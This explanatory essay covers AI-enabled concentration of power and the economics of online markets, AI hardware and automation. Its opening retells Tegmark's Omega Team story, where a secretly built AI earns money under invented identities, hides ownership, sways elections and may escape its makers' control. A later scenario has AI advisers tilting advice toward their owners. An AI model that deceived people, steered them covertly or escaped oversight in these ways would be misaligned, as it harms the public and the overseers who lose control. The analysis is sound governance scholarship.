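# Concentration of power in a few wealthy actors who work unnoticed through the internet

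## The claim, its terms and a story that illustrates it

The worry about concentration of power through the internet is that a few wealthy actors could come to control everyone else before anyone able to stop them noticed. Here, a "wealthy" actor is any individual, company or state with far more money or computing power than those it deals with. Online markets and tools let such an actor sell to the whole world, hire strangers, publish under many names and court politicians, all through companies that appear unrelated. Much of this worry is older than computers, as there were already monopolists, corrupt officials and tyrants. Recent writing on it comes largely from AI governance, the study of how societies should steer artificial intelligence, because advanced AI might do the work for which an ambitious ruler once needed thousands of willing people.

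### The Tale of the Omega Team

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opened his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a short story that illustrates this worry from start to finish. Nautilus magazine published the full story as an excerpt titled *The Last Invention of Man* (2017).

In the story, the Omega Team is a group inside a technology company. The chief executive picked its members himself, and most of their colleagues think they are harmless dreamers. They have secretly built an AI, Prometheus, which is far worse than humans in many areas but very good at programming AI systems. They chose this skill because the mathematician Irving Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in capability as AI systems improve AI systems. They launch Prometheus at nine on a Friday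 morning. By ten it has redesigned itself once, by two in the afternoon it has reached version 5.0, and by nightfall the team turns to making money.

Their first market is Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small paid tasks such as transcribing audio or classifying images. Customers never meet the workers, so they can't tell that a program did the job. Prometheus can handle about half of the task categories. The team rents computers from Amazon's own cloud service and works under thousands of accounts that it opened months earlier in the names of invented people. Each dollar spent on rent earns more than two dollars. Customers pay after about eight hours and the team reinvests the money immediately, so its stake doubles three times a day. The growth stops at about $1 million a day because tasks are running short and earning more would draw attention.

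The team starts a media company, with no public link to itself, that sells animated series made by Prometheus at 49 cents an episode. Computer games would have earned far more, but a game needs full access to the player's machine, and the team fears that Prometheus could use it to escape onto the internet, a risk that films don't carry. The company claims to buy its material from small studios in remote places, where the only real staff do marketing and administration. Revenue reaches $10 million a day within a month of the site's launch and passes $100 million a day after three. The team also builds data centres and hides its ownership of them behind shell companies, which have no real business of their own. The people who run the centres think they manage ordinary cloud facilities.

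The team next turns to inventions. Prometheus writes research reports, and the scientists the team has hired at several sites each assume that colleagues at another site wrote them. A South Korean startup releases a better battery, a Finnish firm releases a cheap solar panel, and a German firm releases a superconducting wire. People see the boom but don't realize that all these firms answer, through intermediaries, to the same people. Over the years, robots replace most workers in manufacturing, transport, farming and several other trades. The firms hire many of the displaced workers for community projects, and local politicians get donations and some of the credit.

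Politics has been part of the plan from the beginning. Within a year of the first launch, the team opens free news channels without advertisements. In divided countries it gives each faction its own channel, ostensibly under a different owner. At first the team uses the channels only to build trust, but about two years after Prometheus' launch it begins to use them to persuade. Support grows for seven slogans: democracy, tax cuts, cuts to government social services, cuts to military spending, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. Most of these shrink the state, and companies take over the services that governments give up. More democracy also gives more influence to whoever owns the most trusted media. Parties with this programme win by landslides, with candidates whom Prometheus has selected. The team's companies fund a body called the Humanitarian Alliance, whose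 budget eventually dwarfs those of all governments combined. A few dictators resist and fall to coups or uprisings. The story ends with one power running the planet for unstated purposes.

In a podcast interview, Ask Biologist's *Life 3.0*, Tegmark said that people are too fixated on robots, and that he wanted readers to understand how much power intelligence gives even without a robotic body. He left the ending open so that readers would ask themselves which ending they wanted. He wrote the story for the fourth chapter, but his editor suggested opening the book with it. According to SuperSummary's study guide, the fourth chapter still returns to the story, and there the team uses Prometheus to set up a police state. According to a review in New Left Review, Tegmark thinks Prometheus would sooner or later escape the Omegas' control, in which case they would not be in charge. Reading the story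 as a tale about a secret clique is therefore fair, though other readings are possible.

The tale is very weak evidence, because Tegmark decides that the films are hits and that the lawyers never make a mistake. Whether anyone would catch a real Omega Team is a separate question. The tale is useful because it puts the steps in order, so a sceptic can point to the one that looks wrong. Outsiders in the story notice a good deal. Journalists speculate that the media company has a strong AI, and commentators remark on a political agenda behind the new channels. But they fail at attribution, which means establishing who is behind an action rather than just noticing that it happened.

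### Power, influence and control

Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. A gun, a loan and a gift for speeches can all be power. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), adapt Weber's definition and define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, *including* over the resistance of others. The change matters for an actor that works unnoticed, because it can get what it wants while mostly meeting no resistance, since nobody knows there is anything to resist.

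Weber found "power" too broad to be of much use, so he added a stricter concept, *Herrschaft*, translated as "imperative control". It is the probability that a given group of people will obey a given command. His example is a big bank. A bank that can force smaller banks into a cartel because they depend on it has a strong form of influence. It has control if its managers can give the other banks orders, check that they carry them out, and expect obedience whatever the orders are. Weber conceded that the line between influence and control is blurred in practice, and that there are many steps between owing money and debt slavery.

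Wealth, influence and control are therefore different, and the Omega Team gains each in turn. On its first weekend it gains only wealth. It can buy more cloud computing, but no voter or official acts differently because of it. It gains influence once its news channels have won an audience, because viewers change their minds and their votes, though any of them could still stop watching. It has control by the end, when the Alliance has outgrown every government and the rulers who refuse to go along lose their posts. This is a less clear case of control than Weber's bank, since the Alliance mostly pays and persuades people, but it counts as control because refusing no longer works.

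In *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Michael Mann distinguishes four sources of power. Ideological power comes from people's need to find meaning and to share norms and rituals, and economic power from their need to produce, distribute and consume. Military power is the mobilisation of violence; *6 Sources of power*, a summary of Mann's first volume, calls it "the bluntest form of power". Political power is the central regulation of life within a territory, which in modern times mostly means the state. The four are partly independent, and Mann holds that no single one can determine the overall structure of a society. But holders of one kind can often convert it into another. The website Who Rules America?, which builds on his scheme, compares power with energy in physics, which also has no primary form. The Omegas turn economic power into ideological power and then into political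 power, and they need hardly any military power until the dictators hold out.

Mann also distinguishes authoritative power, which works through commands that people knowingly obey, from diffuse power, which spreads without commands, as when a market forces a shopkeeper to cut prices. People tend to experience market pressure as impersonal, even natural, so Mann writes that it "may become almost invisible as a power process". Mann is describing pressure that nobody directs, whereas the worry here is that someone directs it and profits because it appears undirected.

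### Absolute power and extreme power concentration

Absolute power is rule over others that no institution or group has the right or the ability to refuse. Both conditions are necessary. A king whose courts may not overrule him has absolute power only in law if his army might refuse to serve. A general whom nobody can disobey has absolute power in practice, but not in law if the law forbids him to govern. The term implies no minimum size or duration, so a ruler can hold absolute power over one small country for a single year.

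Extreme power concentration is a stricter term. Stead and Hobbs define it by three conditions: AI enables a single actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A case must meet all three, which excludes many situations that are already bad. A billionaire whom nobody has to obey may have acquired a lot of power without disempowering anyone. A dictator whom the army overthrows after ten years did not entrench the disempowerment. Without the requirement that AI enable the acquisition of power, the term also covers routes in which AI plays a small part. It then means that one actor or a small group holds enough power to disempower most people in a way that those people cannot contest or reverse.

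On acquisition, Stead and Hobbs look mainly at unequal access. A developer may keep its most advanced AI systems to itself, or may release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Access to software is of little use without compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. By their figures, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Some actors, such as a government that already has a large security apparatus, would also gain more than others from the same technology. The resulting disempowerment can be political, economic, military or epistemic (affecting what people can know and believe), categories similar to Mann's.

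Entrenchment, the least familiar part of the claim, means that a state of affairs, such as one group's rule, has become very hard to reverse. Writers on AI often call it lock-in. One mechanism that Stead and Hobbs describe is human redundancy. People have kept a stake in the order they live under because somebody needed them as workers, customers or soldiers. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, a payment account or a code editor, could take over some of that work, and other machines could take over more. A ruler might also hold a lead in AI that no rival can close, or build values into AI systems that outlive the person who chose them.

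The Omega Team easily meets the first condition. It also disempowers the majority, because by the end most people have very little say. Polls in the tale repeatedly find that most people think their lives are improving, but the definition depends on whether they still have a say, not on whether they are content. Whether the team's power is entrenched remains unclear, since Tegmark ends the tale before anyone tries to remove the new government.

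### The argument in five premises

These terms let us state the worry as an argument. The closest published version is *Extreme power concentration*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. *Extreme power concentration* starts from the automation of work, while the worry about online actors starts one step earlier, with markets in which a few sellers have already grown large. The combined argument has five premises.

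1. Networked markets, and later AI, make a few actors very rich. Online, one seller can serve the whole world, and if AI replaces workers, income that used to go to them goes to the owners of the AI.
2. Wealthy actors can turn wealth into control. In Mann's terms they convert economic power into the other kinds until other people can no longer effectively refuse them.
3. They can do this unnoticed. Either nobody sees that anything is happening, or people see the effects and cannot tell who is behind them, at least until it is too late to act.
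4. AI replaces the people whose cooperation rulers needed. Weber observed that ruling a considerable number of people normally takes a staff, and a staff can refuse; an AI-enabled coup, in which machines stand in for the soldiers and officials, is the extreme case.
5. The result would last. The people under such a regime would have no labour to withhold and no force to set against it, and the regime need not end when its founder dies.

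The conclusion is that this concentration of power would differ from earlier absolute rule. Past rulers, however brutal, depended on many other people and eventually died. If the premises are true, a future ruler might escape both limits, and might gain power without a visible seizure that could warn everyone else.

Some of the premises matter more to the conclusion than others. In many societies a few people grow very rich and use their wealth to buy influence, and nobody would call those societies a new kind of tyranny. The claimed outcome would be new mostly because the people in power could replace other people's cooperation and because their power would be permanent. Secrecy only explains why the rest of the world would not step in while it still could. The argument might even hold without secrecy, if an actor grew so fast that others were already too weak to respond when they saw what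 was happening. Without the premise about cooperation, the argument would describe only a familiar kind of ruler, who is very rich but must still keep soldiers and officials loyal.

"Unnoticed" can also mean several things, and some versions of the worry don't require a conspiracy as elaborate as the Omegas'. In an invented scenario from 80,000 Hours, a famous company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029 and wins three of the nine seats on a government council that oversees all American AI development. By 2035, the AI systems of Apex and a second company draft most of the council's proposals, assess the options and filter the news that citizens read. Everybody knows who owns these systems, but people cannot see that the advice leans slightly and consistently towards the interests of the companies that built them. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the article, described a simpler version in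 an interview with 80,000 Hours, in which voters are getting richer and happily elect whoever offers them most, while a handful of oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment behind the scenes.

80,000 Hours calls the economic routes to such an outcome quite speculative, and says the experts it consulted disagree about whether seizures of power, economic forces or the erosion of people's ability to understand events matters most. It is especially worried about the combination, because each could strengthen the others. Money buys influence over what people hear, and people who cannot tell what is going on are poorly placed to stop others from getting richer. If that is right, the truth of one premise would make others more likely, so multiplying five separate probabilities would understate the risk, but any of the premises could still be false.

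## How global online markets give a few sellers most of the trade

The Omega Team could sell its series at 49 cents an episode because a finished film costs almost nothing to show to one more viewer. This low added cost is one of four mechanisms that tend to concentrate online trade among a few sellers. The others are the superstar effect, network effects and the improvement in quality that comes from having more users. All four can operate without AI or secrecy, and the strength of each varies by market.

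### Four mechanisms

Software, films and news are expensive to make and very cheap to copy. Suppose two companies each spend $10 million writing an accounting program. The one with ten million customers has spent $1 per customer, and the one with a hundred thousand has spent $100. The larger company can charge $5 and make a large profit, but that price would ruin the smaller one. A bakery can't spread its costs this way, because every extra loaf takes flour and oven time. AI is somewhere in between. Training a model is a one-off expense, like writing the program, but every answer takes chip time and electricity, so a company with many users also needs many data centres.

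Cheap copying lets one seller serve everybody, and the economist Sherwin Rosen gave a reason why most buyers would choose the same seller in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). Listeners don't treat several mediocre concerts as a replacement for one excellent concert, so at similar prices most of them choose the better singer, even if she is only slightly better. Before recordings existed, she could fill only one hall a night, and everyone else had to settle for another singer. Once she can sell recordings to all of them, she makes most of the sales. In Rosen's model, small differences in talent therefore become very large differences in income.

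Suppose there are a hundred towns with 10,000 customers each, and nobody can buy from outside their own town. The best maths teacher in each town makes $2 of profit per customer and earns $20,000. Then the internet joins the towns into one market of a million customers. If everyone agrees on who is best, and she can record her lessons, she earns $2 million and the other ninety-nine lose their trade, although some of them may be almost as good. Real markets rarely go this far, because people speak different languages and like different teachers, and some want a teacher who can answer questions. These differences leave room for other suppliers. Customers in ninety-nine of the towns also get a better teacher than they had before, and this benefit is a large part of why such markets grow.

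A network effect makes a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro set out the standard economic model in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985). In the simplest case, a messaging service with *n* users has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 60 users form 1,770 pairs and 40 users form 780. The larger network has 1.5 times as many users but about 2.3 times as many possible pairs. The second ratio probably overstates its advantage, since most people only want to reach a few dozen others and would happily use the smaller network if those people were on it.

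Katz and Shapiro also found that buyers choose partly by how large they *expect* a network to become, so a product can win because people thought it would, even if a rival was as good. They found too that companies with large networks tend to resist compatibility, which companies with small networks tend to want. If the two networks in the example let their users message each other, all 100 people can reach one another, which makes 4,950 pairings, and the larger network loses its lead.

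Network effects can also be indirect. People buy a games console because many games exist for it, and studios write games for the console that many people own. Chatbots have little direct network effect, because one person's chatbot doesn't get better just because someone else signs up. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, benefits more from indirect effects. Programmers have spent years writing software for its chips, so a buyer who switches to another make has to replace or adapt some of it.

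The fourth mechanism is that having more users can improve a product's quality. When people click on the third search result instead of the first, the search engine can use those clicks to improve its ranking. A better ranking attracts more users, who supply more clicks. The millionth click on a common search adds almost nothing, but a large engine still gets more information about rare searches than a small one does. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) describes a similar loop in which access to compute allows better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more compute. The article is a narrative review, so it explains how the loop could work but doesn't measure how strong it is.

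The hiring of skilled AI workers has become more concentrated. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a database of about 535 million employment records to follow people who left AI jobs for other companies. The 10% of firms that hired the most of these people took 55.8% of them in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. The researchers also estimated that in the United States, a firm with twice the accumulated hires of another attracts about 2.06 times as many new ones (an exponent of 1.046). In Southeast Asia, it attracts 2.36 times as many (1.239). For workers outside AI, the exponent was slightly below one everywhere, so such a firm attracts slightly less than twice as many.

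So hiring AI staff does seem to help a firm hire more of them later, though only slightly in the United States, and some firms may simply be better places to work year after year. In 2022, AI hiring was still less concentrated than other hiring, where the top tenth of firms made about 83% of hires.

### Measuring concentration

The most influential evidence that trade has moved to a few large firms comes from *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), by the economist David Autor and four co-authors. They used US census data from 1982 to 2012, before the AI boom, on six broad sectors, including manufacturing, retail and finance. In all six, the largest firms in a typical industry increased their share of sales. Retail changed most, with the four largest firms roughly doubling their share. Sales became concentrated faster than employment did, which Autor and his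 co-authors connect with the falling share of income that goes to workers.

They interpret this largely as Rosen's effect applied to companies. Customers can compare offers more easily, so more of the trade goes to the most productive firms. As evidence, they found that productivity and patents tended to grow faster in the industries that concentrated most. This account is fairly benign, since the leaders grew by outperforming their rivals. But Autor and his co-authors add that a firm that won fairly can later use its position to keep others out. National figures are also a poor measure of how many sellers any one shopper can choose between. For example, when a chain opens in a hundred towns, the national market becomes more concentrated even though each town gains a shop.

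Competition authorities compare markets using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the sellers' market shares in per cent. The index is 100 for a hundred sellers with 1% each, 2,500 for four with 25% each, and 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, so a single firm with more than about 42% is enough to put a market over that threshold.

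The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law together with the Department of Justice, announced that the 2023 merger guidelines remain in effect after the change of administration in 2025. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, argued that rewriting guidelines takes a lot of time and money and that agencies should do it sparingly. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter of that year, still treats the 2023 text as current. The 1,800 threshold is a test for mergers, so a company does not break the law just by selling in a market above it.

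### Market shares in AI

Stead and Hobbs cite an 83% share for Nvidia in the AI chip market, by value, in the first quarter of 2026. The square of 83 is 6,889. The remaining 17% would add at most 289, if a single rival held all of it, so the index is between 6,889 and 7,178, almost four times the threshold.

The 83% is an estimate, because chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales. It also depends on how one prices chips that a company designs for itself. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from an AI research organisation, counts Nvidia's chips at the price customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit. It has counted Google's own chips, called TPUs, at what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom. This makes Nvidia's share of sales larger than its share of computing power, which Epoch AI puts at over 60%, with Google's and Amazon's chips making up much of the rest.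 A 60% share still gives a concentration index of at least 3,600, so the market is highly concentrated on either measure.

Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs its chips but does not make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, according to Stead and Hobbs. A 90% share alone contributes 8,100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration.

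Ownership of the finished chips is more spread out. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If the five had equal shares and every other owner were tiny, the index would be only about 1,000. The true figure is higher because their shares are unequal, but five large owners can hold most of a market while the index stays below 1,800. Shares of ownership can also differ a lot from shares of cloud sales, since some owners, such as Meta, buy chips mainly for their own products.

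Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle together own about 70% of AI compute. This casts doubt on the claim by Stead and Hobbs that the first three alone control over two-thirds. If both figures were right, Meta and Oracle would have little more than 4% between them, yet Epoch AI lists Meta among the world's four largest owners. The two figures might refer to different dates or to different kinds of control. Epoch AI's figure seems safer to use for ownership.

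Frontier models are the most capable AI models available at a given time. Few companies make them, but those companies are harder to rank by market share. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, wrote in 2025 that the main players had hardly changed in two years. It listed Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and noted that Microsoft backs OpenAI while Amazon and Google back Anthropic. A concentration index would count all of these as independent sellers despite those ties. The companies are also all American, and Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four.

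### Turnover, imitation and falling prices

Market shares at one moment don't show whether the same company will lead next year. The capability index just mentioned combines many tests into one score, and the top place on it is hard to keep. OpenAI's GPT-4 held it for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended that run in February 2024, and the lead changed hands 17 times between then and June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and the second-longest, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

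This is good evidence that an early lead in AI does not automatically last. If Marciniak's loop from compute to customers and back were strong and fast, the leader of early 2024 should have pulled away. But the seven-week figure is for individual models, so a company that replaces its own best model stays in front for longer. The company with the top score also doesn't win the whole market, because a business that has built its software around one supplier is unlikely to switch every seven weeks to gain a few points.

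The same few companies may also take turns, as AI Now's list seems to show. Li and colleagues found a looser version of this pattern in hiring. They defined a core as the tenth of firms best connected by the movement of workers between them. In the United States, 72.6% of the core for AI workers remained in it the next year, compared with 90.5% for other workers. In Southeast Asia, the figures were 32.0% and 79.8%. Outside firms therefore had a better chance of entering the core for AI workers than in ordinary labour markets, even as that core took a growing share of the workers. The data end in 2022, before the current boom in AI investment.

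Open-weight models put competitive pressure on the leaders. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The gap was 8 points on its index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a longer lag on some abilities, with 6–7 months for cyber capabilities as of October 2026 and about 7 months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of furniture at various stages of assembly. Smaller open models that run on a single consumer graphics card have trailed the frontier by a year or less.

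A company that charged a high price for last year's capability would therefore be competing with a model that people can download for free. Epoch AI concludes that companies would find it hard to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability, and that they have to keep building better models or offer better services around them. For anyone worried about control, though, a six-month lag in cyber capabilities may matter more than the same lag in office software, because an intruder may need only a few weeks. The lag would also matter more if AI progress sped up sharply, as in an intelligence explosion.

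Prices have also dropped steeply. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens when it launched in March 2023. In July 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o mini at 15 cents and said that users on a public chatbot leaderboard preferred it to GPT-4. The price of roughly comparable quality thus fell two-hundredfold in sixteen months, though the newest models cost far more than 15 cents.

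Falling prices for AI models are weaker evidence of competition than they seem, because a monopolist whose costs fall will usually cut its prices too in order to sell more. The cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen a great deal. Thin profit on each token would show strong competition, but a list of prices doesn't include profit. Still, the combination of falling prices, short leads over rivals and good free substitutes would be strange in a market controlled by one seller. At the level of models, the evidence favours the view that a small group of companies is competing hard, rather than that one company has won.

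### Whether the competition reaches the hardware

All of these competitors need chips. Since models go out of date within months, each company must keep spending on the next one, and much of the money goes to the companies that supply computing power. Tough competition between models can therefore make the owners of the hardware richer. Marciniak also writes that several models may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. Few newcomers can spend on the scale of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which early in 2026 projected capital spending of $175–185 billion for the year, nearly double its 2025 figure, and later raised the projection.

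Nvidia faces real competition in chip design, mostly from its own customers. Google owned more AI compute than anyone else at the end of 2025, largely because it designs its own chips. Amazon designs chips too, and AMD sells chips that compete directly with Nvidia's. Epoch AI's database lists Google as beginning to sell its TPU chips to outside customers such as Anthropic in 2026, which would make Google a rival seller. But these challengers are already among the largest companies in the world, so their success might reduce Nvidia's share without bringing in anyone new.

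The companies that supply the chip designers mostly face less competition. Epoch AI estimates the supply of processors for AI chips from TSMC's revenue, a method that makes sense only if rival designers largely share that manufacturer. A customer who switches from Nvidia to Google therefore still relies on the same factories in Taiwan. The designers also share memory suppliers, as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all memory of the type these chips use. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on components for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips between early 2024 and late 2025. A new factory of TSMC's standard costs well over $10 billion and takes years to build, so competitors can't catch up with TSMC in four months, as an open-weight developer can with a model.

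Epoch AI judges that the companies building the best models probably do not use most of the world's AI compute yet. But OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the world as a whole, and the top developers could take a much larger share within a few years. For now, buyers of computing power can go to several large owners. If a few developers used most of it themselves, outsiders would find it harder to catch up, and the quick turnover of recent years might slow.

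### What competition authorities have achieved

The largest US victory so far came in August 2024, when a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he barred Google from making exclusive distribution contracts and ordered it to share some of its search data with rivals. Sharing the data is meant to weaken the loop in which clicks improve the ranking and the ranking attracts more clicks. But the judge refused the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser. AI Now counted the cases against both Google and Meta as major wins in 2025, but in November of that year another judge ruled that the FTC had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly, partly because so many people had moved to TikTok.

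The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to let competing products work with theirs. In the example of the two networks, this would give everyone access to all 100 people. The results have been poor so far. *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), a survey by the law firm Mayer Brown, counts 56 formal compatibility requests to a single mobile platform, none of which had led to a working technical solution.

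In AI, authorities have mostly not intervened. Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, one of the challengers AI Now recalled from 2023, including its chief executive, and licensed its technology without buying the company. The British authority treated this as a merger and cleared it, while the European Commission lacked jurisdiction to decide. Mayer Brown reports that US agencies have not yet acted against any such deal, though Ferguson said in January 2026 that the FTC was examining whether companies design them to avoid notification. A large company can therefore absorb a small rival's people and know-how with little constraint from merger rules.

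Merger rules may get stricter in Europe. Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Draft Merger Guidelines* describes a draft that would let the Commission object to a merger because it adds to a company's stock of data or entrenches a dominant position. The draft also gives more weight to the benefits of scale, since European governments want companies large enough to compete with American and Chinese ones. In the United States, the law firm Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) finds that antitrust agencies favour negotiated settlements, and that the top antitrust post at the Department of Justice has had no permanent holder since the acting head left in June 2026.

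The clearest intervention in hardware came before the AI boom. In 2020, Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, whose processor designs many of Nvidia's competitors use. The FTC sued to block the deal in December 2021, and Nvidia abandoned it two months later. Arm stayed independent, but Nvidia went on to dominate AI chips mainly by selling its own products. US law allows a company to hold a monopoly won this way, as long as it does not use unlawful means to protect it.

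## What changes if AI capital replaces human labour

A company that dominates its market still has to share its income with its workers, because its machines and software are of little use without people to run them. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would end this dependence, and that nearly all income would then go to the owners of capital. Ownership is already very unequal, and the most promising assets, young AI companies, mostly belong to their founders and to large private investors. Trammell and Patel conclude that unless governments redistribute heavily, almost everything will eventually belong to whoever is richest when full automation arrives, or to their heirs.

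### From complements to substitutes

Capital here means everything productive except labour, such as machines, buildings and computers. A tailor gains a lot from one sewing machine and almost nothing from a third. If the owners of sewing machines keep buying more, each machine earns less, and tailors can ask for higher pay because they are now scarce relative to machines. Trammell and Patel think this is why the French economist Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past when he argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate from generation to generation unless wars or other shocks interrupt it. In their view, saving by the rich has pushed wages up, which has mostly offset its effect on inequality.

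A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. The leading economies have also grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries. If machines could already produce goods without workers, they could build more machines, and each improvement in technology would have permanently raised the growth rate.

A sewing robot that needs no tailor is different, because the hundredth robot can make as many shirts as the first. Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how strongly firms switch between capital and labour when relative prices change. If wages rise 10% compared with the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. The usual formula is the CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

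Y = A[aKʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ]¹ᐟʳ, where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the general level of technology and *a* is the weight of capital. If capital and labour each earn what their last unit adds to output, the formula gives

capital's income ÷ labour's income = [a/(1 − a)] × (K/L)ʳ

Suppose capital starts with 40% of income, so the ratio of capital income to labour income is 40/60, or 0.67, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, so the ratio falls to a tenth of that, 0.067, and capital's share falls to about 6%. With an elasticity of 2, r is ½, so the ratio is multiplied by the square root of ten, to 2.1, and capital's share rises to about 68%.

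| Elasticity | Capital's share after the rise | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 68% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 87% | 4.6 times | unchanged |

At an elasticity of 2, wages nearly double while labour's share of income falls by almost half. So the argument is about people's relative position and doesn't require anyone to get poorer. Trammell and Patel later added a note that people might still work after full automation, perhaps for very high wages. They use "full automation" to mean that machines are plentiful and could make everything people value, or a close substitute for it.

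### Whether labour's share would fall to zero

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income a good deal but doubts the share would reach 100%. People only pay for another machine if it earns enough to cover its loss of value and to reward them for waiting. Albrecht puts that reward at 3–5% a year.

Suppose the elasticity in the formula is 2, capital at first earns 12% a year, machines lose 5% of their value each year, and savers require a 3% return after that loss. The return falls as capital accumulates, reaching the required 8% when capital has grown about fivefold. Capital then stops accumulating, with its share at 60%, so the tenfold increase in the table would never happen.

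Better technology could remove this limit. If it doubled what the same machines and workers produce, the return in this example would never fall below 9.6%, and capital would accumulate without end. But fast progress also makes machines obsolete sooner. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the chips used for AI lose 30% of their value a year. At that rate savers would need a return of about 33%, and Albrecht stresses that the next machine would have to earn that much no matter how many already existed.

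The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, replies that it makes no sense to ask how easily capital replaces labour once it has done so. He is right about the endpoint that Trammell and Patel describe, but Albrecht is asking whether an economy would get there. Albrecht's calculation suggests that a capital share of 60% or 70% would be much easier to reach than 100%, though even 60% would be a very large change.

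The outcome also depends on whether AI can do every essential task or only most of them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models both cases. If some essential tasks still need people, workers move into those tasks, where they are scarce and well paid, and labour keeps a stable share of income in the long run. If AI can do all of them, labour's share falls towards zero. So does the share of AI software, because anyone with the hardware can run more copies of it. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of chips and robots, which remain scarce.

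In *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson of the business newsletter Stratechery expects people to keep finding work. He points out that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and only about 1% do now, while the rest moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. The comparison is reassuring if AI takes over only some kinds of work, as the tractor did, but less so under full automation, because machines would by definition be able to do the new jobs too.

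His better argument is that people prefer human lovers, artists and podcasters even when a machine is technically superior, and would pay for human work because it is human. Patel replies, in an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, that a taste for restaurants and sport wouldn't hold back the growth of everything else. Suppose owners reinvest 90% of their income and spend a fifth of the rest on human services. Workers would then earn only 2% of the owners' income. If the owners spent most of their income instead, the same taste would give workers a substantial share. So a lasting demand for human work probably keeps many people employed, but it limits inequality only if the rich spend much of their income.

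Official figures for 2026 show labour's share of US output falling. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that American workers received 53.0% of the output of the nonfarm business sector in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The first decimal is not reliable, because the figures are revised. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) gave 52.9% for the second quarter, which is below the third-quarter record, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics has presumably raised that figure since. The Bureau confirmed for Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* that it had already revised an earlier record.

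These figures are weak evidence that AI is replacing labour. The labour share has been falling for decades, and Daily Sabah attributes the fall partly to weaker unions and factories moving abroad, with AI as a possible recent cause. Workers' hourly pay also still rose 1.0% after inflation over the year to the third quarter, though output per hour rose 2.1%.

### Who would own the machines

A high capital share would matter less if everyone owned the same amount of capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares, and the poorer half own 1%. Many people of modest means have most of their wealth in a house, which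 can't be used to build or run robots.

Companies not listed on a stock exchange raise inequality further because ordinary savers can rarely invest in them. These companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They may list their shares later, as Elon Musk's SpaceX did in June 2026, but anyone who buys then has missed the earlier growth.

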